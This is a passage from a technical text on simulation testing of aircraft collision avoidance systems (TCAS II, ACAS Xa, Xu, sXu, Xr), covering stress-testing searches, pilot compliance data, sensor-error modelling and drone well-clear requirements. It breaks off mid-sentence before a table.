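A regulator replacing TCAS II is especially interested in encounters that the old system handles and the new one doesn't. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, adapted the method in 2018 to look for them. Two simulators run side by side on the same seeds, one with ACAS Xa on both aircraft and one with TCAS II version 7.1. The final reward is

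(R if ACAS Xa has an NMAC, otherwise −d₁) − (R if TCAS has an NMAC, otherwise −d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the smallest distances in the two simulations. Each step also adds the logarithms of both probabilities. Take R as 1,000 and leave out the step rewards. If ACAS Xa has an NMAC and TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, the score is 1,600. If both have an NMAC, it is 0. If ACAS Xa misses by 200 feet and TCAS by 700, it is 500, which tells the program that it is getting warmer.

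The same seeds produce the same flights only until the two systems act differently. After that, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Part of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the intruder's later behaviour rather than the advice. The paired random tests that regulators use hold the original flight paths fixed, so they separate these two causes better.

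The researchers ran a search of 3,000 rounds from each of 2,700 starting situations. Each search took three hours on a single processor, so the whole set took about 8,100 processor-hours. They kept the ten best paths from each search, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained an NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS, and all 28 came from only 10 starting situations. The 2018 reward heavily penalized pilots for accelerating hard against an RA, to avoid results that the ACAS X team already knew about.

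Many of the failures involve high vertical rates. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. ACAS Xa instructed both to level off, but they couldn't do so before crossing. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no alert and the aircraft passed safely. In another failure, one aircraft turned while climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute, and TCAS resolved the encounter by alerting earlier. Lee and colleagues connect such failures with the late alerting of ACAS Xa, which also spares pilots many unnecessary RAs.

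For the 2020 paper, Lee and colleagues swapped the systems and looked for encounters in which only TCAS failed. They found 39 NMAC paths from 22 starting situations, which was 39 per cent more paths than in the other direction. They found this reassuring and in line with random tests that favour ACAS X. The percentage is unreliable, though, because one search can return up to ten paths from the same starting situation. Counting starting situations instead gives 22 against 10. Both counts measure how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft would meet in those situations.

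The details of the TCAS failures are more informative than their number. In one, TCAS told two aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the advice shortly before they did. Keeping to the first RA would probably have worked. This looks very much like SA01c, the fault whose fix was no longer in CP112E. In two others, TCAS chose or reversed a direction at about the time the aircraft were crossing. Each response came several seconds late, so the aircraft crossed three times and had an NMAC on the third. In one of these, a vertical chase with both aircraft descending, ACAS Xa avoided the NMAC with an early "do not descend" followed by a "climb". The researchers think better tracking of the intruder's vertical rate may explain part of the difference.

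### Other ways of searching

AST keeps the starting situation fixed and searches for what happens next. In *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) instead searched for starting situations, using a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. Nine numbers describe each encounter, including the speeds of both aircraft, the time to closest approach and the planned distances there. The program simulates a population of encounters, keeps those that cause the most trouble, mixes their numbers, alters some at random and repeats.

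Random disturbances also affect the flights, so the program ran each encounter 100 times and averaged the score 10,000 / (1 + d), where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. A collision scores 10,000, and a miss by 9 units scores 1,000. A situation with a high average is thus dangerous most of the time, whereas AST can return a single unlucky path from a situation that is nearly always safe. Five generations of 200 encounters took about five minutes on a laptop.

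Most of the worst encounters were approaches from behind, with one drone descending and the other climbing towards its tail. Between 80 and 90 of every 100 runs of these encounters ended in a collision, compared with fewer than 5 for a head-on encounter. Zou and colleagues suggest that the slow closing speed made the risk look small until the drones were so close that any disturbance could bring them together.

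It is unclear whether the real ACAS Xu has this weakness, because the researchers had no access to its software and wrote their own version from Lincoln Laboratory's early technical reports. TCAS II is also known to have difficulty with slow closure, so the result is a good reason to test the official software on slow overtaking, though it isn't evidence that the software fails there.

AST has since moved from tree search to neural networks. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, completed in 2021 and presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS sXu. They counted a failure when two drones came within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They used proximal policy optimisation, which trains a network to choose disturbances and adjusts it in small steps towards choices that earned more reward.

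A network that chooses the descent rate directly performed significantly better than tree search. One possible reason is that the network can learn that steeper descents are worse, while tree search treats seeds as unrelated, so when one descent almost causes a failure, it has no way to pick a seed that would produce a slightly steeper one. Lipkis and colleagues varied the dynamics of the aircraft and the coordination between them, and found failures very effectively. They also argue for automatic search because ordinary random testing often needs an expert to point it at the dangerous encounters, while an independent check is supposed to find problems that the experts didn't foresee.

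### How far the results can be trusted

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches of 2015, the program found no NMAC. Lee and colleagues say that either there was none to find from that start or the search stopped too soon. With random sampling, 3,000 independent encounters without an NMAC would put the true rate below about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand rounds of a guided search give no such limit, because each round depends on the earlier ones and the program deliberately ignores most possibilities. Only a mathematical proof can rule out failures altogether, and it applies only to the model it uses.

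EUROCONTROL compares undiscovered faults to black swans, which may exist even if nobody has seen one, but maintains that looking for faults makes it less likely that serious ones remain. That is reasonable if the search includes the kinds of encounter in which faults occur. The examples that Lee and colleagues describe from their differential search don't include the "level off" fault that EUROCONTROL found in vertical chases. EUROCONTROL tested a later version of the system, so the fault may not have existed in 2018, but Lee and colleagues also started their search from the American encounter model, which leaves out the fastest climbs.

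The estimated likelihood of a failure depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the probabilities. Lee and colleagues give a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of their NMACs, but this is a probability density, not the chance that the NMAC will happen. Any exact 50-second flight can have a tiny density, even an ordinary one. The density can help to rank paths, but it doesn't include how likely the starting situation was. In one of the ACAS Xa failures, the researchers couldn't see how real aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

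The most likely path also may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in a single way, with probability one in a million, and another in 1,000 ways, each with probability one in 100 million. AST would return the first, although the second is ten times as common. To find out which kind is more common, engineers have to go back to random sampling, perhaps concentrated on the region the search has identified.

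The choice of which variables to leave random also limits what the search can find. In the ACAS X studies, the sensors had no errors, and every pilot followed every RA after a fixed delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later changes to the RA. A search with those settings could not have found the Überlingen collision, in which the Tupolev's crew never followed their "climb" RA and kept descending.

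## Simulations that vary sensor errors and pilot behaviour

Most simulations of collision avoidance systems use ICAO's standard pilot model, which matches the response that TCAS II assumes. The pilot responds to the first RA after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.25 g and a vertical rate of usually 1,500 feet per minute. For reversals and strengthened RAs, the acceleration is 0.35 g. In this model, every pilot follows every RA, and the response does not vary from these values.

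If an aircraft in level flight receives a "climb" RA 25 seconds before closest approach, the standard pilot gains about 460 feet by then. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to react gains about 335 feet, because each second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet, and a pilot who ignores the RA gains nothing. Halving the acceleration reduces the standard pilot's gain by only about 40 feet.

### How pilots respond in service

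Pilots get little practice with real RAs. In core European airspace an RA occurs about once every 7,259 flight hours, according to figures that Stroeve (2023) of the Dutch aerospace centre NLR collects in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would meet one about every ten years. Estimates of how often pilots follow them vary widely:

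| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| US radar, 20 large airports, 2008–2016, "climb" and "descend" RAs | Pilots responded to 62%, leaving out parallel approaches |
| European radar, 2021 report | Pilots followed 38%, and ignored or flew against 58% |
| European radar, 2022 report, 1,176 RAs | After 8 seconds, pilots had ignored or flown against 10% of all first RAs, and 27% of "climb" and "descend" RAs |
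| Survey of 3,800 pilots in 95 countries | Pilots did not follow about 11% |

The 38 per cent figure comes from EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection and Serviceability* (2021). In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski add that compliance had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the RA, though pilots still flew almost a third of RAs incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' federation IFATCA and the pilots' federation, reports that the aircraft went the opposite way in 34 per cent of cases.

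The 2022 report separately classifies weak responses, in which the pilot changes vertical speed in the right direction but not by enough, and these made up 31 per cent. Much of the gap between the two European reports probably comes from how they classify such cases. Even the lowest estimates of non-compliance, 10 and 11 per cent, are above the 1 pilot in 18 (about 5.6 per cent) at which EUROCONTROL expected ACAS Xa to have the lower overall risk between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

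The standard pilot model's main error is assuming that every pilot responds to an RA. Pilots who do respond are fairly close to the model. In recordings of 79 RAs from four European airlines, their initial delay averaged about 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their accelerations were mostly a little below the standard.

However, these compliance rates may not apply to real emergencies. In the survey, 45 per cent of the pilots who gave a reason for not following an RA said that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. The danger is nearly always small when an RA is issued, and pilots may ignore RAs more often in those cases. If so, a simulation that applies the average rate to aircraft on a collision course would overstate the risk. But pilots sometimes also ignore RAs when a collision is imminent, as happened at Überlingen.

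### Putting the randomness inside the encounter

Conventional studies simulate each encounter once, with perfect sensors and standard pilots, and adjust the results afterwards. For altimeter errors, analysts make the same correction as EUROCONTROL, turning each simulated vertical separation into a chance of an NMAC. To allow for pilots who ignore RAs, they simulate the encounters again with one pilot not responding and take a weighted average:

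P(NMAC) = R × P(NMAC if both respond) + (1 − R) × P(NMAC if one ignores the RA)

where R is the assumed probability of a response. The formula leaves out encounters in which both pilots ignore their RAs, as well as slow pilots and pilots who ignore the first RA but follow the next.

Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, describe an alternative called CAVEAT, which NLR and the company everis built for EUROCONTROL. It is an agent-based simulation, meaning that each pilot, sensor and avoidance system is a separate component that reacts to the others. (Netjasov, Vidosavljevic and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Validation of a Mathematical Model of ACAS Operations for Safety Assessment*, had earlier modelled TCAS, pilots and controllers in a similar way.) CAVEAT runs the same encounter many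 times and draws new random values each time. In the 2023 study these were:

- **Altitude.** Each altimeter has a fixed error for the whole run, with a standard deviation of about 54 feet at 12,000 feet, and a small fluctuation of about 5 feet. The fluctuation changes gradually, since each second's value is 0.88 times the last one plus fresh noise.
- **Range and bearing.** Range has a fixed error with a standard deviation of 125 feet and a second-by-second error of 50 feet. The bearing error is 12 to 18 degrees.
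- **Pilots.** The delay averages 5 seconds for a first RA and 2.5 for later ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Acceleration varies by about 0.04 g. The pilot may also ignore an RA, with a chance that can depend on whether they followed the one before.

Every run of an encounter uses the same original flight paths, and pilots keep to them horizontally. The vertical paths differ between runs only because the collision avoidance system's advice and the pilots' responses differ.

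Small errors can have large effects because the avoidance system repeats its calculation every second. An altimeter error can change the first RA, which changes how the aircraft moves, which changes the next RA. In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with TCAS II are descending and one pilot ignores the RAs. In one run, the other pilot gets "level off" and then "climb", and the aircraft pass 1,380 feet apart. In another, that pilot gets RAs to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft pass 53 feet apart. Of 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in an NMAC with TCAS II and 5 with ACAS Xa.

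A pilot who responds late to an RA can cause a worse outcome than one who ignores it. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes a simulation in which two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa pass 659 feet apart when both pilots respond in the standard way. If one pilot ignores the RA, ACAS Xa has the other aircraft climb, and the two pass 450 feet apart. If that pilot instead responds late, they begin to level off just as the instruction reverses to "descend", and the result is an NMAC.

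### One encounter by both methods

Stroeve, Blom and colleagues simulated an encounter in which two aircraft fly level at the same altitude on crossing paths and would collide. In the conventional simulation with TCAS II, one aircraft descends, the other climbs, both level off about 20 seconds later, and they pass 900 feet apart. The researchers then ran the encounter 10,000 times with each of three sets of random variation. The table gives separations in feet, and only 0.5 per cent of runs had separations smaller than the figures in the "lowest" columns.

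| Setting | TCAS II, average | Lowest | NMACs | ACAS Xa, average | Lowest | NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one run | 900 | – | none | 1,200 | – | none |
| Sensor errors | 783 | 525 | none | 1,061 | 725 | none |
| Also varied delay, climb rate and acceleration | 867 | 555 | none | 1,146 | 796 | none |
| Also an 80% chance of following each RA | 963 | 0 | 0.58% | 1,054 | 0 | 1.14% |

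With sensor errors, each aircraft climbed in about half of the runs and descended in the other half, since tiny altimeter errors determined which one seemed higher. The average separation with TCAS II fell by 117 feet. Most of that loss occurred because the "level off" RAs came two to three seconds earlier, and at 1,500 feet per minute each aircraft climbs or descends 25 feet less for every second lost.

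The conventional correction for altimeter error would predict fewer low results than the random runs produced. With a 54-foot error on each aircraft, the combined standard deviation is 76 feet, so the correction would spread the results around 900 feet and put the lowest 0.5 per cent below about 700 feet. In the random runs, the lowest 0.5 per cent were below 525 feet.

The last row shows why averages can mislead. ACAS Xa kept the aircraft farther apart on average but had twice as many NMACs, a difference too large to be chance in 10,000 runs. With TCAS II, every separation below 400 feet was very close to zero, as we would expect if neither pilot had manoeuvred. With ACAS Xa, separations were spread between 0 and 400 feet, so some of its NMACs probably happened even though at least one pilot had responded. These results come from one encounter, so they can't show which system is safer overall.

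### The 2023 comparison

Stroeve's 2023 study applied the method to far more encounters. In four sets of 50,000 encounters each, the aircraft were on course for an NMAC at 12,000 feet. In one set both aircraft flew straight, in another at least one turned, in another at least one changed its vertical rate, and the last combined turns with vertical changes. In four more sets, used to measure induced risk, the aircraft were on course to pass just outside NMAC distance. Both aircraft always carried the same system, either TCAS II version 7.1 or a development version of ACAS Xa without ADS-B. For random settings, the study ran each encounter 20 times, or a million runs per set.

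To test the conventional correction for altimeter error, Stroeve compared it with direct simulation of the same errors. These are the NMACs per 10,000 encounters:

| Encounters | TCAS II, simulated | TCAS II, conventional | ACAS Xa, simulated | ACAS Xa, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With turns | 20.7 | 19.6 (−5%) | 0.66 | 0.40 (−39%) |
| With vertical changes | 17.6 | 16.3 (−7%) | 15.9 | 13.2 (−17%) |
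| With both | 38.6 | 36.5 (−5%) | 40.4 | 36.6 (−9%) |

In straight encounters there were almost no NMACs to compare. In the other encounters the conventional figure was always too low, and the gap was larger for ACAS Xa. The conventional figures come from only 50,000 runs per set, so a gap of 5 per cent could be due to chance. But a second comparison, with a million runs on each side and range and bearing errors in both, gave gaps of 6 to 8 per cent for TCAS II and 9 to 26 per cent for ACAS Xa. The bias is credible because the gaps are consistently in the same direction. The largest gap, 39 per cent, amounts to only about 26 NMACs per million encounters.

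Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the conventional method. They repeatedly adjusted its penalties after looking at simulation results, and if those results underestimated the effect of altimeter errors, the logic could have become less robust to those errors. The rules of TCAS II are more general and were not optimised in such detail. Nobody has tested this explanation. Doing so would require optimising a table again with the errors included.

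Each cell in the main results gives the number of NMACs remaining per 10,000 encounters, with TCAS II before the slash and ACAS Xa after it.

| Setting | Straight | Turns | Vertical changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor errors, standard pilots | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 11 / 7 | 31 / 20 |
| All sensor errors, standard pilots | 0 / 0 | 21 / 0.5 | 18 / 16 | 39 / 34 |
| Pilots always respond, but vary | 0.2 / 0 | 23 / 3 | 23 / 21 | 46 / 49 |
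| 10% ignore the first RA but may follow later ones | 12 / 14 | 39 / 31 | 47 / 43 | 76 / 95 |
| 10% ignore every RA | 111 / 103 | 134 / 119 | 163 / 154 | 195 / 211 |
| One pilot always ignores RAs | 48 / 22 | 106 / 103 | 213 / 153 | 333 / 398 |

Stroeve concludes that pilot performance matters most, then the type of encounter, then sensor errors. That ranking depends heavily on the assumption about non-response. If each pilot independently has a 10 per cent chance of ignoring every RA in an encounter, neither pilot responds in 1 per cent of encounters. Those encounters all remain NMACs whatever the system advises, and they account for 100 of the NMACs in each cell of the fifth row. When pilots always respond and only their timing and acceleration vary, these variations add 5 NMACs for TCAS II in the vertical-change set, fewer than the 7 that sensor errors add.

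The fifth row is also easy to predict. Both pilots respond in 81 per cent of encounters, one in 18 per cent and neither in 1 per cent. Weighting the second row and the last row by the first two shares, and treating an NMAC as certain when neither pilot responds, gives 153 NMACs for TCAS II with vertical changes, against 163 in the full simulation. The other cells agree within 10 per cent. For pilots who never change their minds, the conventional formula therefore mostly needs an extra term for encounters in which neither pilot responds. The full simulation matters more for pilots who reconsider, because their responses depend on the sequence of RAs. Such pilots appear to be common, since compliance in radar data was considerably better with later RAs than with first ones.

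These encounters don't represent real traffic, because Stroeve drew speeds, turns and climbs evenly from fixed ranges, whereas far more aircraft fly straight than turn and level off. Stroeve therefore gives no overall risk ratio and draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

### Remote pilots and ACAS Xu

The pilot of a large drone has a harder task. Besides vertical and horizontal RAs, ACAS Xu displays headings and vertical rates to avoid, starting some minutes before closest approach. These help the drone stay "well clear" of other aircraft, which means keeping a much larger separation than the one that defines an NMAC. The pilot has to choose a manoeuvre, often after asking a controller.

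NASA tested an early version of ACAS Xu with people at the controls in June 2019. Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, found that pilots consistently met the five-second limit for first RAs, but that compliance dropped substantially when the system updated the target heading of a horizontal RA. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, report that pilots in the test followed 94 per cent of vertical RAs, both first and later ones. For horizontal RAs, compliance began at 94 per cent and was below 50 per cent from the fourth update onward. The NASA researchers attributed this decline to the large number of updates. A simulation with a fixed compliance rate can't reproduce it. Pilots took an average of 17 seconds to act on the well-clear guidance, including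 the time to talk to a controller.

Stroeve and colleagues built a model of a remote pilot with up to 40 adjustable settings. In their simulations, the pilot turned just far enough to leave the forbidden headings, and turned back towards the planned course as soon as the display allowed it. They simulated 72 encounters in which two drones, both carrying ACAS Xu, were on course to collide.

In one of them, the drones flew at 120 knots with 45 degrees between their courses, one climbing and the other descending. With a delay of 14.5 seconds, including 10 for a controller's approval, they wavered a little and then passed. With a delay of 4.5 seconds, they had still not passed each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after the original collision time. Each drone turned away until the warning disappeared, turned back towards its course, got the same warning and turned away again. Stroeve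 and colleagues call this a livelock, a term from computer science for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. The drones stayed safely apart but together flew almost nine nautical miles farther than planned. When the simulation included sensor errors, the small disturbances broke the cycle in 7 of 10 runs.

Faster reactions made this encounter worse, but they helped on average. When pilots followed the guidance both horizontally and vertically, drones failed to stay well clear in 2 of the 72 encounters with the short delay and 7 with the long one. The failure rate ranged from about 1 to 28 per cent across all the simulated delays and ways of following the guidance, with and without sensor errors. A failure rate for ACAS Xu is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the simulated pilot.

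Stroeve and colleagues think real pilots and controllers would probably not let such a cycle continue. Their model also omits right-of-way rules, under which only one of two converging drones usually has to give way. But in Stroeve's overview, livelocks occur even when only one drone manoeuvres. The livelocks arise because ACAS Xu has no information about where either aircraft intends to go, so it can't determine when returning to course is safe. An autopilot that strictly followed its guidance could get stuck in the same cycle.

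NLR has since designed an alternative in which drones share their planned routes and the system proposes a new one. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) report in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* that this system always kept the drones well clear in a set of horizontal encounters, while ACAS Xu failed to do so in 25 per cent of runs. Eight of nine professional remote pilots preferred the proposed routes, and the ninth had no preference. However, the pilots judged from videos, and the ACAS Xu videos showed the simulated pilot making repeated turns that a real pilot might have avoided.

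### How far the standard studies flatter the system

A risk ratio from simulations in which pilots promptly follow advisories is too optimistic as a forecast for real flights. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski put the estimated reduction in collision risk from TCAS II at a factor of about 5, rather than the 20 found in EUROCONTROL's simulations, and say that better compliance would increase the reduction.

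Regulators mainly want to know whether ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS II. The standard pilot can serve as a shared baseline for this comparison, because errors that affect both systems equally cancel out. However, Stroeve's results show that some errors affect the two systems differently. In encounters with both turns and vertical changes, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II with standard pilots but worse with every more realistic pilot model. The conventional treatment of altimeter errors also favoured ACAS Xa. If EUROCONTROL's estimates had the biases of Stroeve's vertical-change set, the 16 per cent advantage they give ACAS Xa would shrink to about 6 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because nearly all the remaining risk in EUROCONTROL's study came from unequipped intruders, which Stroeve didn't simulate.

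The standard studies also tested non-response separately, and ACAS Xa had up to 47 per cent less risk when one pilot ignored the RA. But in Stroeve's encounters with one pilot ignoring RAs, ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs in only three of the four sets, though the advantage with turns was tiny, and it had 20 per cent more in the fourth. Tests of a pilot who never responds also do not cover a pilot who responds slowly or changes course halfway through.

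The overall advantage of ACAS Xa remains plausible, but the narrow statistical margins understate the uncertainty about its size, and the advantage may not hold in every kind of encounter. Stroeve recommends that regulators use sensor and pilot models that differ from the designers', because simulations that repeat the designers' assumptions can't show whether the system was tuned to them.

The firmest result is that pilots who ignore RAs have a large effect on the number of NMACs. In the vertical-change set, when a tenth of pilots ignored every RA, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa reduced the NMACs from 163 to 154. Keeping TCAS II but having those pilots reconsider at each new RA reduced the NMACs to 47. ACAS Xa has nearly the same cockpit display as TCAS II, so it gives pilots little new reason to comply. Some Airbus aircraft can already follow RAs automatically.

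## Simulation tests for drones, large uncrewed aircraft and helicopters

Engineers designed TCAS II for airliners, which climb well, mostly encounter aircraft with transponders and carry a crew who can look out of the window. Drones and helicopters lack some of these advantages. ACAS Xu, sXu and Xr therefore use different manoeuvres and sensors from TCAS II, and they also help the aircraft stay farther from traffic, well before there is a risk of collision.

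Climbing is often not enough for a slow aircraft. Suppose a drone flying at 100 knots gets an RA 25 seconds before closest approach, and its remote pilot responds after 5 seconds. If the drone can climb at only 500 feet per minute, it gains about 160 feet, compared with 460 feet for the standard response at 1,500 feet per minute. If it turns at 3 degrees per second instead, it moves about 1,600 feet to one side of its original path. According to Katz and colleagues, all three systems advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and their vertical advisories use lower rates than those of ACAS Xa. Some new aircraft can also slow down sharply or hover, but studies found little benefit from speed advisories so close to a collision.

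Turns demand more of the sensors because the system needs the intruder's bearing, which transponder replies give only roughly. ADS-B solves this problem for aircraft that broadcast their position. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, so a drone has to detect them with an onboard radar or with visible-light and infrared cameras.

Another option is radar on the ground. A remotely piloted drone also depends on a radio link that can drop out. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated both ground radar and link interruptions. They found that interruptions of up to 3 seconds, the limit in the link standard, were acceptable, and that the accuracy required of ground radar gave reasonable results. Their final test cases assumed the minimum performance the standard allows, so typical equipment may do better.

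### Well clear and near-collision distances

Pilots of crewed aircraft must stay "well clear" of other traffic, and they judge by eye what that means. A drone's detect-and-avoid system replaces the pilot's eyesight, so it needs a numerical definition of "well clear". Starting about 90 seconds before closest approach, the system suggests headings and vertical rates that keep the drone well clear. If that fails, it issues an RA at about 30 seconds. ACAS Xu provides both the suggestions and the RAs.

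| Event | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of well clear, large drone | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s |
| Loss of well clear, small drone and crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | – |
| NMAC | 500 ft | 100 ft | – |
| NMAC proposed for two small drones | 50 ft | 15 ft | – |

The time in the first row is a modified version of tau. With r for the range and D for 4,000 feet, it is

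modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

and it counts as zero once the range is below D. A large drone has lost well clear when modified tau is at most 35 seconds, the two aircraft are within 450 feet vertically, and their present courses would take them within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally. On a collision course at a closing speed of 60 knots, this happens at a range of 1.0 nautical mile. At 300 knots it happens at 3.1 nautical miles.

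The sensors have to detect the intruder even earlier. In NASA's 2019 test, remote pilots took an average of 17 seconds to act on well-clear guidance, and in that time two aircraft closing at 300 knots come 1.4 nautical miles nearer. The drone therefore has to detect the intruder at least 4.5 nautical miles away to begin its turn before the loss of well clear, and the turn takes additional time.

Lipkis and colleagues used the small NMAC in the last row to search for failures of ACAS sXu. The usual definition suits aircraft the size of airliners, but for two drones, nearly all events inside 500 feet would be harmless. The usual NMAC covers an area 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. The small one covers an area 100 feet wide and 30 feet high, which is 67 times smaller. Suppose one drone passes another in level flight, with its path equally likely to lie anywhere near the other drone. If each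 is 6 feet wide and 1 foot high, they touch in about 1 of 125 small NMACs, but in only 1 of 8,300 usual ones.

Simulations of these systems report the risk ratio and the loss-of-well-clear ratio, which is the probability of losing well clear with the system divided by the probability without it. Some studies also grade the severity of each loss, because aircraft that lose well clear can pass 600 or 3,900 feet apart.

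### From traffic to a required risk ratio

TCAS II and ACAS Xa offer a natural yardstick, since a new system for airliners should be at least as safe as the old one. For large drones there was no old system, so regulators have to work out how low the risk ratio must be. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, part of a NASA effort to support the first US standards for detect-and-avoid systems, describes the approach. Analysts estimate how often drones would encounter other aircraft and how dangerous those encounters would be without any avoidance, then compare the result with a target level of safety:

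required risk ratio = target collision rate / (encounters per flight hour × probability of an NMAC in an encounter × probability that an NMAC is a collision)

In an invented example, a drone has one encounter every 50 flight hours. One encounter in 1,000 would become an NMAC if neither aircraft manoeuvred, and one NMAC in ten would be a collision. The collision rate without avoidance is therefore 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 per flight hour, or two collisions per million flight hours. If the target is one collision per ten million flight hours, the system needs a risk ratio of 0.05 or lower.

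The required risk ratio falls from 0.05 to 0.025 if encounters become twice as frequent, and rises to 0.1 if another safeguard, such as an air traffic controller, independently prevents half of the collisions. Whether a system passes also depends on the mix of intruders, because it performs better against some than others. Suppose its risk ratio is 0.02 against aircraft with transponders and 0.15 against those without. The system passes with an average of 0.046 if 20% of intruders have no transponder, but fails with an average of 0.059 if 30% have none.

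The encounter rate and the NMAC probability have to use the same definition of an encounter. The NASA-backed study counted an encounter when modified tau was at most 100 seconds and the altitude difference at most 2,000 feet. A broader definition would produce more encounters, each less likely to end in an NMAC, and the two changes would cancel out. An analyst who combined the rate from one definition with the probability from the other would get the wrong requirement.

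### ACAS Xu against two older systems

A committee of RTCA (2020), the US body in which manufacturers, regulators and researchers write equipment standards, reviewed the simulation results for ACAS Xu before approving its standard. The simulations mainly compared ACAS Xu with DAIDALUS, software for staying well clear, combined with TCAS II for last-minute RAs. Simulated pilots responded to a first RA after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3.

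Both systems met the safety guidelines, but with ADS-B, drones using ACAS Xu lost well clear more often than those using DAIDALUS. DAIDALUS did better on the two milder grades of severity, and ACAS Xu did better on the two most serious, which include near-collisions. This was deliberate, because although earlier alerts would have prevented more of the mild cases, they would have interrupted pilots more often. The committee responsible for detect-and-avoid systems accepted this trade-off and allowed ACAS Xu to depart from the committee's rules on alert timing in seven areas.

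Even so, ACAS Xu gives remote pilots a lot to do. In one study its "corrective" alerts, which call for a manoeuvre to stay well clear, were about eight times as frequent as RAs from TCAS II. The developers halved the number of times a horizontal RA changes its target heading, and found no loss of safety. Having fewer changes probably helps, because remote pilots in NASA's test had followed fewer than half of the later ones. The simulations couldn't measure how much it helps, because the simulated pilots follow every RA.

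Lincoln Laboratory tested ACAS Xu with aircraft of different agility, simulating 300 million encounters for each chart. How fast the drone could turn had fairly little effect on the risk ratio. In some cases the risk ratio fell as the drone became less agile, because ACAS Xu then alerts more readily. A less agile drone can therefore have a low risk ratio but more alerts. Pilot delay mattered more than the ability to accelerate hard.

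These encounters came from Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model, which describes crewed aircraft. Drones can fly differently, for example by circling over a forest fire for hours.

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the stress tests. They extended the FAA's encounter generator, which had earlier exposed the unnecessary reversals in TCAS II version 7.1, with 13 classes of horizontal manoeuvre. ACAS Xu had fewer NMACs than both older systems in most classes. The comparison was, if anything, unfavourable to ACAS Xu, since its simulated pilots waited for an RA while those using DAIDALUS also responded to a warning that comes about 15 seconds earlier. More specialised tests gave these results:

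| Test | Encounters | Result for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated turns | 13 classes of encounter in which pilots follow only horizontal RAs | 45.6% fewer NMACs than without coordination, but more in two classes |
| Several intruders | Two constructed sets of 250,000, and a set modelled on traffic around Los Angeles | Far fewer NMACs than TCAS II, though some Los Angeles encounters remained unresolved |
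| Crossings with limited climb | 100,000 encounters similar to those of the SA01 fault | As many NMACs as TCAS II or fewer |
| Weak climbs and turns | Encounters with a high-altitude, long-endurance drone | Fewer NMACs than TCAS II, but more than DAIDALUS in some classes |

In the two classes where coordination made things worse, NMACs rose by an average of 15.9 per cent. The testers pointed out that in one class the NMACs were concentrated at speeds below 100 feet per second (about 59 knots), which they considered unrealistic. In the other class they found no link with speed, and the increase is still not fully explained. They treated a class as a problem only if it had more than 50 NMACs and a deterioration above 25 per cent, and neither class met both conditions.

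ACAS Xu did well against several intruders because it can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. TCAS II can only send an aircraft up or down, which doesn't help when there is traffic both above and below it.

None of these figures apply directly to small drones. ACAS sXu uses the same core method as ACAS Xu, but with different tables and smaller distances.

### NASA's early runs of ACAS Xr

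ACAS Xr has to work for helicopters and air taxis, which fly and climb slowly and spend much of their time near the ground, where TCAS II gives no RAs. *NASA-CAL Analytics ACAS Xr v1 Integration* (Adami, Calhoun and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of the first version. These were development simulations, run mainly to get the new software working in a simulator, and the logic has changed since.

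The researchers combined planned air-taxi trips designed at Virginia Tech and planned drone cargo deliveries from the company Intelligent Automation with 21 days of recorded Southern California traffic from 2017. Keeping the original departure times would have produced very few encounters, so the researchers started every flight at the same moment and looked for pairs that came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically. They trimmed each encounter to two minutes. This gave about 3.5 million air-taxi encounters and about 7 million cargo encounters, each with a single intruder.

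The aircraft with ACAS Xr could turn at 3 degrees per second and climb or descend at 1,000 feet per minute. The simulated pilot took up to 19 seconds to respond to the first corrective alert, including time to talk to a controller, and 5 seconds to respond to an RA. Before the researchers switched ACAS Xr on, the encounters looked like this:

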